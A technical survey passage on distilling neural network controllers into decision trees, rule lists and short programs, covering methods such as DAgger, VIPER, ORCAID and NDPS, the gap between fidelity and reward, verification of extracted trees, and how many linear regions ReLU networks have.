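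Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which on-policy queries help because of what the learner can represent. The expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but its second action, which corrects any mistake in the first, is simple. A learner with only recordings has to imitate the complicated pattern, whereas DAgger can skip it and learn the correction. They call the example somewhat contrived, but fitting a small tree involves a similar choice about where to use its few tests.

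In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain that a learner that can't reproduce the expert everywhere must make some mistakes, and has to interact with the environment to find out which ones seriously hurt its performance. They also warn against concentrating on the expert's states, because a weaker learner may be unable to reach them. For example, a robot gains little from being able to finish a backflip from the halfway point if it can't get halfway.

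### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts every disagreement equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a wrong action could cost more. Each round starts in the same way as DAgger's. VIPER runs the current tree, labels the states it reaches with the network's actions, and adds them to the data. It then draws a new sample from all the data, choosing each state $s$ with probability proportional to

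$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

$V(s)$ is the total reward the network would collect from state $s$ onwards. $Q(s,a)$ is the total if the controller takes action $a$ first and the network takes over afterwards. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst possible action in $s$. VIPER fits a tree to the new sample with the standard learner CART, repeats the process, and keeps the tree that performs best in tests.

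For example, suppose three actions are worth 100, 99 and 98 in one state and 100, 40 and 0 in another. The weights are 2 and 100, so the second state is 50 times as likely to enter the sample. Using the worst action to set the weight is crude, however, because a state with values of 100, 100 and 0 also gets a weight of 100, even though the two best actions are equally good. VIPER may then use tests to tell those two actions apart.

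Some networks output $Q$ values. For networks that output only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of those probabilities instead. The weights then depend on how strongly the network favours some actions over others, which may not reflect how much the choice of action affects the reward.

Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one of the surrogates $\hat g$ satisfies

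$$J(\hat g)\le J(f)+T\varepsilon_N+\tilde O(1),$$

where $J$ is now the negative of the total reward and $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest achievable average error after multiplying each error by its state's weight. The term $\tilde O(1)$ is a constant apart from logarithmic factors. The number of rounds must be on the order of $w_{\max}^2T^2\log(1/\delta)$, where $w_{\max}$ limits the weighted error in any state.

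The factor $u$ in DAgger's bound disappears here because the weights already account for how much loss a mistake in each state can cause. This matters when only a few states are critical. Suppose a surrogate errs at 1% of 200 steps, always in states with a weight of 1, but a mistake elsewhere could cause a loss of 100. DAgger's bound assigns every error the largest possible loss, so it allows a total loss of 200. The weighted bound allows a loss of 2, ignoring constants in both bounds.

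The theorem assumes a convex loss, meaning that averaging two surrogates' parameters never gives a loss above the average of their losses. Trees don't meet this condition, since two trees with different tests have no natural average that is also a small tree. The guarantee therefore covers a version of the method for other surrogates, and VIPER applies the same procedure to trees as a heuristic. DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover trees either, for the same reason.

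### Tree sizes in Pong

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the Atari game Pong, with a network that won all 21 points in every test game. The network took images as input, while the trees received measurements such as the ball's position and speed. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games each. For comparison, they fitted trees with DAgger. For each method, they recorded the smallest tree that reached a given score, counted as points won minus points lost.

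| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees are between 4 and 27 times smaller. The table covers one game and has no margins of error, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Bastani and colleagues suggest that VIPER did better because it prioritised critical states.

The perfect tree is still hard to read because 384 of its 769 nodes are tests, while Craven's limit for a readable tree was 31. Accepting a score of 20 instead of 21 reduces the tests to 63. VIPER's main purpose was to produce controllers that software could verify, and software can handle far more tests than a person can.

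On other tasks, the extracted trees varied widely in size. A tree with a single test balanced a pole on a cart for the full 200 steps. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

### Giving up agreement where it matters little

A smaller tree with the same score is more useful as a controller, but it may be less faithful to the network. Suppose a tree disagrees with the network in two regions and has one test left, which can correct either region. One region contains 20% of states, each with a weight of 1, and the other contains 2% of states, each with a weight of 50. DAgger would correct the larger region, bringing fidelity to 98%. VIPER would correct the smaller region because its weighted error is 100, compared with 20 for the larger one, and fidelity would be only 80%.

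Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show that a surrogate that agrees more with the network can earn much less reward. The largest reward is through a side exit near the left end, and a reward almost as large is at the right end. The network walks left and takes the exit. A surrogate that always walks left disagrees with the network in only one state, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. One that always walks right earns nearly the full reward, despite disagreeing with the network almost everywhere along the corridor.

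Disagreements between nearly equal actions, like most of those in Craven's elevator tree, barely affect performance, so VIPER does not correct them. Its Pong results include no fidelity scores, so it is unknown how much agreement it gave up there. A tree can also score well in tests and still disagree with the network in a harmful way. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but verification software found a starting position from which the tree missed the ball and the network did not.

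*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) introduces OVI, an algorithm that queries the expert in states the learner reaches but does not try to match the expert's actions. Instead, it picks, from a set of candidates, the value function that rates the expert's actions furthest above the learner's. It then shifts the learner towards actions that this function rates highly, and repeats these two steps. The learner only has to represent how good each action is, which can be simpler than representing the expert's exact choices.

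One experiment compared OVI with cloning and DAgger on four control tasks. The expert had two layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger both performed well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still performed well with only two. On-policy queries alone therefore did not make up for a learner that was too small. The learners were networks, so the results are only indirect evidence about trees.

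OVI also needs its on-policy queries. Viano and colleagues prove that, with recordings alone, the number of runs a learner needs can grow with the number of states, even if there are only two candidate value functions.

Another experiment used a task with a huge number of equally good ways to act. OVI matched the expert's reward much sooner than DAgger did, but the total variation distance between its runs and the expert's did not shrink at all, whereas DAgger's did. A surrogate meant to explain a network needs to behave like that network, so DAgger would be more useful for this purpose despite its slower progress.

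### Extracting short programs

A surrogate controller can also be a short program. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, extracted programs from a network that drove a simulated racing car using 29 sensors. The user supplies a sketch that limits the form of the program. For the racing car, the sketch allowed if-statements that choose between PID controllers. These standard controllers set an action by combining the current gap between a sensor reading and its target, the sum of recent gaps and the rate of change.

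One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two sensors. Its target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track and 0.40 otherwise, both in the simulator's scaled units.

The search method, Neurally Directed Program Search or NDPS, starts with sensor readings from a lap driven by the network. It looks at programs similar to the current one and picks the program $e$ with the smallest total gap

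$$\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\lVert e(h)-f(h)\rVert,$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of sensor histories collected so far. The new program then drives a lap, NDPS queries the network on the readings from that lap, and the answers join the collection. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes this as imitation learning through DAgger. Verma and colleagues point out a difference, though, which is that NDPS uses the network only to guide its search for a program with a high reward. It stops when the reward no longer improves, even if a closer match is possible.

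They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows average lap times in minutes and seconds.

| Controller | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program search without the network | 2:07.09 | no program finished |
| NDPS without queries on the program's own laps | no program finished | no program finished |

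Without on-policy queries, 12 hours of search produced no program that could complete the race on either track. On the easier track, this was worse than not using the network at all. Verma and colleagues explain that the search had no guidance once a program strayed even slightly from the network's path. This result supports on-policy querying more directly than VIPER's tree sizes do, because both VIPER and the version of DAgger it was compared with used such queries.

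The finished programs did not drive like the network, however. They were 13% slower on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. Their steering was also much smoother, with a standard deviation of 0.13 on the easier track compared with the network's 0.60. Smoother steering may be desirable, but it makes the program a poor guide to how the network steers.

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, call the loss of performance in such an extraction the distillation gap. Their method, PROPEL, reduces this gap by changing the target as well as the program. It adds a neural network's output to the current program's output and trains the network to improve the combined controller. It then uses DAgger-style queries to extract a new program from the combined controller, and repeats both steps. PROPEL also saves the states from earlier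 rounds and queries the new target on them, so it needs fewer new runs.

Verma and colleagues prove that, under assumptions including a convex cost function, extraction errors don't build up from one round to the next. In their experiments on three control tasks, PROPEL improved significantly on earlier methods. But the final program is no longer a surrogate for the original network, because PROPEL repeatedly replaces the target with one built around a program.

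### Several trees acting together

When several controllers share an environment, each one's mistakes also change the states the others encounter. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to this case in two ways. The simpler version, IVIPER, extracts one tree at a time while networks control all the other agents. Each tree therefore learns with expert partners, but is then used with other trees. If two defenders must cover two targets, a tree that has learned to rely on its partner going left has no examples of what to do when the partner goes right by mistake.

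MAVIPER runs all the trees together and queries the networks in the states that the whole group reaches. It also changes the weights. For agent $i$ in joint state $x$, the weight is

$$w_i(x)=\mathbb E_{a_{-i}}\Big[Q_i\big(x,f_i(x),a_{-i}\big)-\min_{a_i}Q_i\big(x,a_i,a_{-i}\big)\Big],$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the action of agent $i$'s network, $a_i$ is any action the agent could take, and $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of the others. The weight averages over what the others might do and does not assume that they act like their networks.

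MAVIPER then grows the trees together, one level at a time. Before choosing a test, it predicts which action each finished tree will take in every recorded state. It ignores states in which too few of the trees are likely to match their networks, because one correct action may help little if the partners act wrongly. A tree may therefore ignore a state in which it could have matched its network, so MAVIPER gives up still more agreement than VIPER does.

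Milani and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of six and tested them in three simulated environments, repeating each extraction ten times. Trees from both IVIPER and MAVIPER generally outperformed trees fitted only to the networks' own runs, and MAVIPER's trees coordinated better. These comparisons measured how well the trees performed, not how often each tree chose the same action as its network.

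## Do surrogate policies still agree when states or environments change?

How much a surrogate controller gains from on-policy querying depends on the task. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, measured the gain on three standard control tasks by turning trained networks into lists of if-then rules. Each list is a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, and the first rule whose conditions hold sets the action. On these tasks, each condition compares one feature with a threshold. The thresholds divide each feature into 2 to 12 bins, and finer bins lead to more rules.

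The study fitted some of the lists only to states from the network's own runs. It fitted others with DAgger, which also queries the network at the states the rules reach. It used 15 networks each for CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), and five for LunarLander (landing a spacecraft softly). It ran each list for 300 episodes. The table shows average returns, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of results.

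| Task | Network | Rules from the network's states only | DAgger, 2 bins | DAgger, 12 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 221 | −467 to −240 | −201 | 155 |
| CartPole | 489.8 | lower than with DAgger | about 210 | 479.6 |
| Acrobot | −84.3 | about the same as with DAgger | −87.2 | −84.7 |

On LunarLander, the rules fitted only to states from the network's own runs crashed the spacecraft at every resolution, even though finer rules agreed with the network more often on held-out states from those runs. With DAgger, the average return became positive at six bins, although it never reached the network's.

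The three tasks differ in how easily a controller can recover from a mistake. In Acrobot, the arm can swing again after a wrong push, but a spacecraft that crashes in LunarLander cannot recover. DAgger's bound accounts for how hard it is to recover from one wrong action, so it makes sense that on-policy queries mattered most on LunarLander.

High agreement on the network's states also did not guarantee a high score on CartPole. A list of nine rules matched the network on about 90% of held-out states but scored only about 210. At 90% agreement, the two would disagree about 49 times in a run of 490 steps.

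Garrido-Merchán measured agreement only on states from the network's runs. The higher returns of DAgger's lists suggest that they also agree with the network more often in the states they reach themselves, but a list can earn a high return while choosing different actions. On LunarLander, even the finest lists, with about 300 rules, matched the network on only about 78% of the states from its runs. The paper attributes the remaining gap in return to the task's eight features, because dividing that many features finely with thresholds takes many rules.

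The form of the surrogate mattered too. On CartPole, decision trees fitted with on-policy queries scored 76 to 79 points more than the lists, averaged over all resolutions. Moving the lists' thresholds to where a tree learner would put them did not narrow the gap on average.

### Adding noise around visited states

A learner can also query the network at states near those it visits, before any surrogate has reached them. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines this with on-policy querying for networks with continuous actions, such as how hard to push. Its surrogate is a set of rules in which each condition compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Each rule then computes the action with a linear formula.

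ORCAID first runs the network and groups the states it visits into clusters, so that states near the start, which occur in every run, don't dominate the data. It then picks a cluster at random, adds noise to the cluster's centre and queries the network at the result. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues wanted to focus the queries on the states that matter for the task and on their surroundings. They chose this over sampling the whole state space at random, which scales poorly with the number of features.

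They used noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on five of their nine tasks and less on the others, with features scaled from 0 to 1. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 features, they used 0.01. Noise adds up across features, so a standard deviation of 0.15 would typically move a Half Cheetah state by about 0.6. It moves a Mountain Car state, which has two features, by about 0.2.

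After fitting the rules, ORCAID runs them and queries the network at the states they reach. It keeps the states where the rules' action differs widely from the network's, clusters them, adds noise and queries the network again. The loop ends when the return falls or no such states remain.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied the same sampling and DAgger loop to other surrogates, including ordinary decision trees and Cubist, which learns rules that pair single-feature conditions with linear formulas. The table shows five of the nine tasks. Returns are percentages of the network's return, and the gap is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's actions on test data.

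| Task | ORCAID return | ORCAID gap | Tree return | Tree gap | Cubist return | Cubist gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% | 0.012 | 5% | 0.042 | 69% | 0.012 |
| Hopper | 89% | 0.051 | 17% | 0.056 | 86% | 0.046 |
| Lunar Lander | 90% | 0.071 | 39% | 0.102 | 88% | 0.064 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 0.059 | 95% | 0.058 | 101% | 0.036 |
| Half Cheetah | 78% | 0.051 | 47% | 0.072 | 85% | 0.042 |

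Across all nine tasks, ORCAID's rules earned 78% to 103% of the network's return. Cubist was closer to the network on seven tasks and tied with ORCAID on one, so ORCAID's main advantage is its smaller models. Cubist's models were larger on every task, with up to 45 times as many parameters and conditions.

The gap predicts the return poorly. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the tree's gap was only a tenth larger than ORCAID's, but the tree achieved 17% of the network's return and ORCAID achieved 89%. On the double pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same gap but very different returns. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain that small errors can build up and lead to different runs.

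They also changed one part of the method at a time on two tasks. The next table shows each tree's return as a percentage of the network's, using trees of depth three on Pendulum and depth two on Swimmer.

| Version | Pendulum | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92% | 90% |
| No DAgger loop | 92% | 72% |
| Noise of 0.05 instead of 0.15 | 90% | 89% |
| Only five clusters | 68% | 70% |
| Fewer samples | 76% | 72% |

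As in Garrido-Merchán's study, on-policy queries were unnecessary on one task and important on another. Reducing the noise made little difference, though the experiment did not remove it entirely. Having enough clusters to represent the different parts of a run mattered much more. These results are for returns, so the effect of each of these factors on fidelity is unknown.

### When the less faithful surrogate scores higher

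In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) ran each network for 1,000 episodes and fitted trees, linear regression and logistic regression to the states it visited, without any on-policy queries. Two of their three tasks were Atari games with images as input. For these, the surrogates received 16 numbers that a neural network computed from the images, so they imitated only the last part of the decision, from those numbers to an action.

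On the Atari games, the trees earned about as much as the networks. In RoadRunner, for example, they earned 98.9% and 102.7% of the return of two networks trained by different methods. A third network always took the same action in each game, so matching it is trivial. On LunarLander, the trees earned 82%, 55% and 46% of the returns of three networks. These trees failed less badly than Garrido-Merchán's rules without DAgger, perhaps because Qian and colleagues did not limit their size. They printed the trees only to depth three for legibility but scored the full trees.

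One LunarLander network gave a particularly clear split between agreement and return:

| Surrogate | Same action as the network | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Logistic regression disagreed with the network more often but achieved almost twice its return. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one. Putting return first is reasonable when choosing a controller, but not when explaining the network.

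### A larger grid

In the tasks above, the surrogate could reach new states, but the physics and the goal stayed the same, so the learner could run the surrogate and query the network on the states it visited. On-policy queries in the old environment can't cover states that exist only in a new one.

Garrido-Merchán tested this with DoorKey, a task in which an agent on a square grid must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. All the surrogates were fitted on an 8 by 8 grid and tested unchanged on a smaller grid and a larger one. Some surrogates used the coordinates of the agent and objects, while others used relational features, such as whether the agent is facing the key and which move comes next on a shortest path to the door. The table shows average returns over 15 networks.

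| Controller | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 16 by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog rules, relational features | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART tree, relational features | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER tree, relational features | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CART tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

The relational surrogates, both rules and trees, worked on every grid. Both coordinate trees got no reward on the new grids, while the network succeeded there. VIPER's on-policy queries on the old grid did not prevent this failure.

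Suppose the goal is in column 6 of the small grid and column 14 of the large one. A tree that has learned to stop moving right at column 6 will stop eight columns short. Querying the network on the large grid could correct this, but the tree would need new leaves for the new positions, and the next grid size would cause the same problem. The coordinate trees already had a median of more than 350 leaves for the 8 by 8 grid, whereas the Prolog lists had a median of nine rules.

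The relational features include path-finding code that Garrido-Merchán wrote by hand, which finds a shortest path on a grid of any size. The surrogates only had to learn when to head for the key, the door or the goal. Much of their success on new grids therefore comes from the path-finding code rather than from the network's answers.

Fidelity on the old grid did not predict which surrogates would transfer. The Prolog rules matched the network on 90.7% of held-out states and the relational trees matched it on about 98.7%, but all of them did well on the new grids. The experiment measured only returns on the new grids, and similar returns don't prove that the surrogates chose the same moves as the network.

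### Querying every reachable state

A smaller two-room task has only 16,944 reachable states, so Garrido-Merchán could query the network at every one. Even so, lists of six rules disagreed with fully trained networks on about 5% of states, weighted by how often the network visits each state.

With every state known, the effect of these disagreements can be calculated exactly. Let $J$ be the expected total reward, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. For a network $f$ and a surrogate $g$,

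$$J(f)-J(g)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s\in D} d_f(s)\,A_g\big(s,f(s)\big).$$

$D$ is the set of states where the network and the surrogate choose different actions, and $d_f(s)$ is the discounted share of time the network spends in state $s$. $A_g(s,f(s))$ is the extra reward the surrogate would get by taking the network's action once in state $s$ and then following its own rules. States where the two actions are equally good add nothing to the sum.

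Here the sum was about −0.07, so the rules earned slightly more than the network. A bound based only on the 5% disagreement rate allows a difference of 994, because it assumes that every disagreement has the largest possible effect.

### A losing start that 50 games missed

Most tasks have too many states to list, but verification software can still check a small tree. It treats the tree's tests and the rules of the environment as constraints, then searches for a starting position that satisfies them and leads to failure. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so the software has only 16 cases to check at each step, even if there are infinitely many starting positions.

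Such a search found the losing start for VIPER's 31-node Pong tree. The tree had played 50 perfect test games, but a tree that loses from 1% of random starting positions still has a 60% chance of winning 50 games in a row. At the usual 95% confidence level, 50 wins rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

A start from which the tree loses is also a useful query, because running the network from the same position shows whether it shares the fault. In this case it did not, so the solver had found a disagreement that the test games missed. If the network had also missed the ball, the tree would have helped to find a fault in the network. But the solver searches only for failures of the tree, so it can't find a position from which the network loses and the tree wins.

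### Applying a proof about trees to the networks

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from networks that steer groups of five to seven simulated drones, which move on a 20 by 20 grid and send each other messages. Trees fitted to the raw observations matched the networks on 78.2% of held-out examples. Adding hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 97.9%. At a depth of 15, each drone's tree had about 1,800 tests, so these trees are for software to check rather than for people to read.

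Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a probabilistic model and checked 18 properties, of which 16 held. They calculated a 0.3% probability of collision, below their limit of 1%.

The model differs from the trees. It sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one, to allow for leaves where the network doesn't always choose the same action. When it checks two drones for collisions, it represents the other drones by random movements estimated from 1,000 earlier runs. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that this makes the model cautious.

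Farooq and Iqbal estimate the collision probability for the whole group by adding up the probabilities for all pairs. The sum is a valid upper limit if the probability for each pair is correct. For seven drones, which form 21 pairs, the sum was 0.41%. They put the error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points over all pairs. They write that the total would still be well below 1%, but an error of 1.68 points would by itself put it above 1%.

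Simulations of the original networks then gave results within 0.6 percentage points of the calculated ones. This is good evidence that the networks rarely collide under the simulated conditions, but it comes from the simulations and would be just as strong without the extracted trees.

A proof about the trees can say something about the networks without simulation, but only if the two almost never disagree. Suppose both start from the same position in an environment with no randomness. The networks can then fail in a run only if the trees also fail in it or the two disagree at some point. This gives

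$$\Pr[\text{networks fail}]\le\Pr[\text{trees fail}]+\Pr[\text{at least one disagreement in the run}].$$

If fidelity is 97.9% and disagreements are independent, a single drone has only a 1.4% chance of completing 200 steps without a disagreement. The last term is then close to 1, which makes the bound uninformative. If the trees had a proven collision probability of 0.3%, keeping the bound on the networks' collision probability below 1% would require disagreements in fewer than 0.7% of runs. Five drones make 1,000 decisions in 200 steps, so a disagreement rate below 7 per million decisions would be enough.

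The simpler solution is to control the drones with the trees instead of the networks. A proof about the trees then applies to the controllers in use, regardless of how closely the trees match the networks. The proof still depends on the model of the environment, and a proof for a 20 by 20 grid does not cover a larger one.

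## How many linear pieces does a ReLU network have, and could queries cover them?

A 31-node tree has only 16 leaves, so software can check them one at a time. A ReLU network also divides its inputs into pieces, called linear regions, and computes a single linear formula on each. Enough queries in every region would reveal the network's output everywhere, but only the smallest networks have few enough regions for this. The number of regions is a poor guide to the number of queries needed, though, because the same, much smaller set of weights determines all the regions and their formulas.

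### How units cut up the input space

Consider a network with two inputs and three ReLU units:

$$a=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1),\qquad b=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad c=\max(0,\,x_1-0.8)$$

The output is $a+b+c$. Unit $a$, from the thermometer example, is on above the line $x_1+x_2=1$ and off below it. The other two units add a line each, and the three lines divide the plane into seven regions. Each region has its own activation pattern, which is the list of units that are on. Three units allow eight patterns, but here $c$ can't be on alone. If $a$ and $b$ are both off, $x_1$ is at most 0.5, so $c$ must be off too.

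Where $a$ and $b$ are on and $c$ is off, the output is $(x_1+x_2-1)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1-1$. Crossing the line $x_1=0.8$ turns $c$ on, which adds $x_1-0.8$ and makes the output $3x_1-1.8$. The two formulas agree on the line, so the output changes slope there but does not jump.

Units in a second layer receive the first layer's outputs instead of the original inputs. Suppose we add the second-layer unit $\max(0,\,a+b-0.4)$. Its boundary is the line $x_1+x_2=1.4$ where only $a$ is on, $x_1=0.7$ where both are on, and $x_1-x_2=0.4$ where only $b$ is on. These parts join into one bent line that splits three of the seven regions, making ten regions in total.

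Researchers count regions in different ways. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six non-equivalent definitions. Some count every activation pattern, while others merge neighbouring regions that have the same formula. One small network in the paper has between three and seven regions, depending on the definition. Most of the counts below treat each activation pattern as a separate region.

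### The maximum for one hidden layer

When we add the $n$-th line to a plane, it crosses at most $n-1$ earlier lines, so it passes through at most $n$ regions and splits each in two. Three lines therefore give at most $1+1+2+3=7$ regions. With more inputs, each unit's boundary is a hyperplane, the counterpart of a line in higher dimensions, and a similar argument applies. For $n$ units in one hidden layer and $d$ inputs, the maximum is

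$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i},$$

where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ of the $n$ units. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, attribute this result to Zaslavsky, who proved it for hyperplanes in 1975. The table shows how long it would take to make one query per region at a million queries per second.

| Inputs | Units | Maximum number of regions | Time for one query each |
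|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | $1.84\times10^{11}$ | 2 days |
| 10 | 128 | $2.5\times10^{14}$ | 8 years |
| 100 | 64 | $1.84\times10^{19}$ | 585,000 years |
| 100 | 1,000 | $7\times10^{139}$ | $2\times10^{126}$ years |

In the third row, there are more inputs than units, so every one of the $2^{64}$ activation patterns can occur.

Each region would need more than one query. A linear function of 10 inputs has 11 coefficients, including the constant, so determining it takes 11 queries. Someone would also have to find an input in each region first. However, the region count includes regions anywhere in input space, and some of them may contain no valid inputs.

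A single layer usually has the maximum number of linear regions. It has fewer only if its hyperplanes have a special arrangement, such as two that are parallel, which randomly chosen weights almost never produce. Convolutional networks, which are common for images, are an exception because they apply the same small filters at many positions. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the exact maximum for one convolutional layer. With three inputs and four filters that each cover two neighbouring inputs, their formula gives 85 regions, compared with 93 for an ordinary layer of eight units. The gap widens in larger networks.

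### Deep networks, in theory and after training

Depth can multiply the number of regions. The first layers can fold the input space so that many different inputs produce the same values, and a single cut by a later unit appears in every copy. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a construction by Telgarsky that uses $3n+4$ units to produce a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth, so 64 units can produce over a million teeth along a single input dimension.

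Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014 that, for $L$ layers of $n_1,\dots,n_L$ units, none narrower than the number of inputs $d$, the best choice of weights gives at least

$$\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left\lfloor \frac{n_l}{d}\right\rfloor^{d}\right)\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n_L}{i}$$

regions, where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. Serra and colleagues improved this by adding 1 to each rounded number, provided every layer has at least $3d$ units. They also proved an upper bound. For two inputs and four layers of 16 units, their two bounds put the maximum between 73 million and 352 million. A single layer of 64 units has at most 2,081.

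With many inputs, dividing the same number of units among more layers can reduce the maximum number of linear pieces. For 100 inputs, the upper bound for two layers of 32 units each is about $1.0\times10^{19}$, just over half the maximum for one layer of 64. Narrow early layers limit the number of pieces because later layers can't restore the dimensions they remove.

Constructions like the sawtooth are fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and constants, most of the teeth disappeared. They also proved that, with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units. Each unit adds only a few creases because a typical unit's total doesn't swing up and down enough to cross zero many times.

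Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with 95–98% accuracy and counted linear regions along lines through the 784-dimensional input space. Before training, the number of regions was close to the number of units. During training it fell slightly and then recovered, staying within a small factor of its starting value.

In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), they bounded the average number of regions per unit of volume by

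$$\frac{(TN)^d}{d!},$$

where $N$ is the total number of units, at least $d$, and $T$ is a constant that depends on the distribution of the weights. The number of layers does not appear in the exponent. They expect the average total to be at most about that of a single layer with the same number of units.

Exact counts for small trained networks support this. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) trained networks to separate three clusters of points and listed every region. The table compares their average counts for four layers of 16 units with the count for a single layer of 64 units and with the lower bound Serra and colleagues proved for the maximum.

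| Inputs | One layer of 64 | Four layers of 16, best weights | Four layers of 16, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | at least 73 million | 2,128 |
| 3 | 43,745 | at least 7 billion | 54,900 |
| 4 | 679,121 | at least 610 billion | 624,000 |
| 5 | 8.3 million | at least 7.4 trillion | 5.0 million |

The trained networks have between 0.6 and 1.3 times as many regions as the single layer, and thousands to over a million times fewer than the maximum possible with any weights. That maximum is therefore a very misleading estimate for deep networks. But the typical count still rises steeply with the number of inputs. For 784 pixels and 192 units, the bound becomes $2^{192}$ per unit of volume, or about $6\times10^{57}$, so it does not show that queries could cover the regions of an image classifier.

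### How researchers count regions

All these counts use the network's weights, and even with them, counting is hard in the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can count the regions of every network with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, just deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard.

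Serra and colleagues made the first exact counts of linear pieces in trained networks by describing each network as an optimization problem with a yes-or-no variable for every unit. A solver then listed every combination of these values that some valid input can produce. Their digit classifiers had only 22 hidden units, which allow at most 4.2 million combinations.

Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, estimate the count instead. They add random constraints, each removing about half of the remaining patterns, until none are left. If some patterns usually survive 20 constraints, there are probably at least about a million. This method is much faster than an exact count and gives similar orders of magnitude.

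Gaines and Bi start in one region, find the boundaries around it, cross each one into a new region, and repeat. For a network with 128 units in one layer, trained on the eight features of the California Housing data, they stopped after 8 million regions. The formula for a single layer gives about 1.5 trillion regions, so they had visited roughly one in 190,000. For images, they counted regions only in the last layers, treating 5 or 10 hidden features, rather than the pixels, as the inputs.

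### Why most regions matter little

The California Housing data have 20,640 records, so at most 20,640 of the 1.5 trillion regions contain one, or fewer than one region in 70 million. A surrogate that matched the network in those regions would have perfect fidelity on the data but could still differ from it elsewhere.

Regions are also unevenly spread. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, trained networks with two layers of 64 units to tell malignant from benign breast tumours. They counted how often a unit switches on or off along a straight line between two patients. Training reduced the count by 24% between two malignant cases and 22% between two benign ones, but raised it by 19% between a malignant and a benign case. Along lines between random points, the count changed by only 4%. A learner that searches for a class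 boundary between two patients would therefore cross more regions than one that stays within a class.

It is less clear how many regions lie close to individual data points. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) calculated upper limits on the number of regions in small spheres in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*. They found that boundaries tended to move away from training points during training, yet spheres around those points tended to contain more regions than spheres elsewhere.

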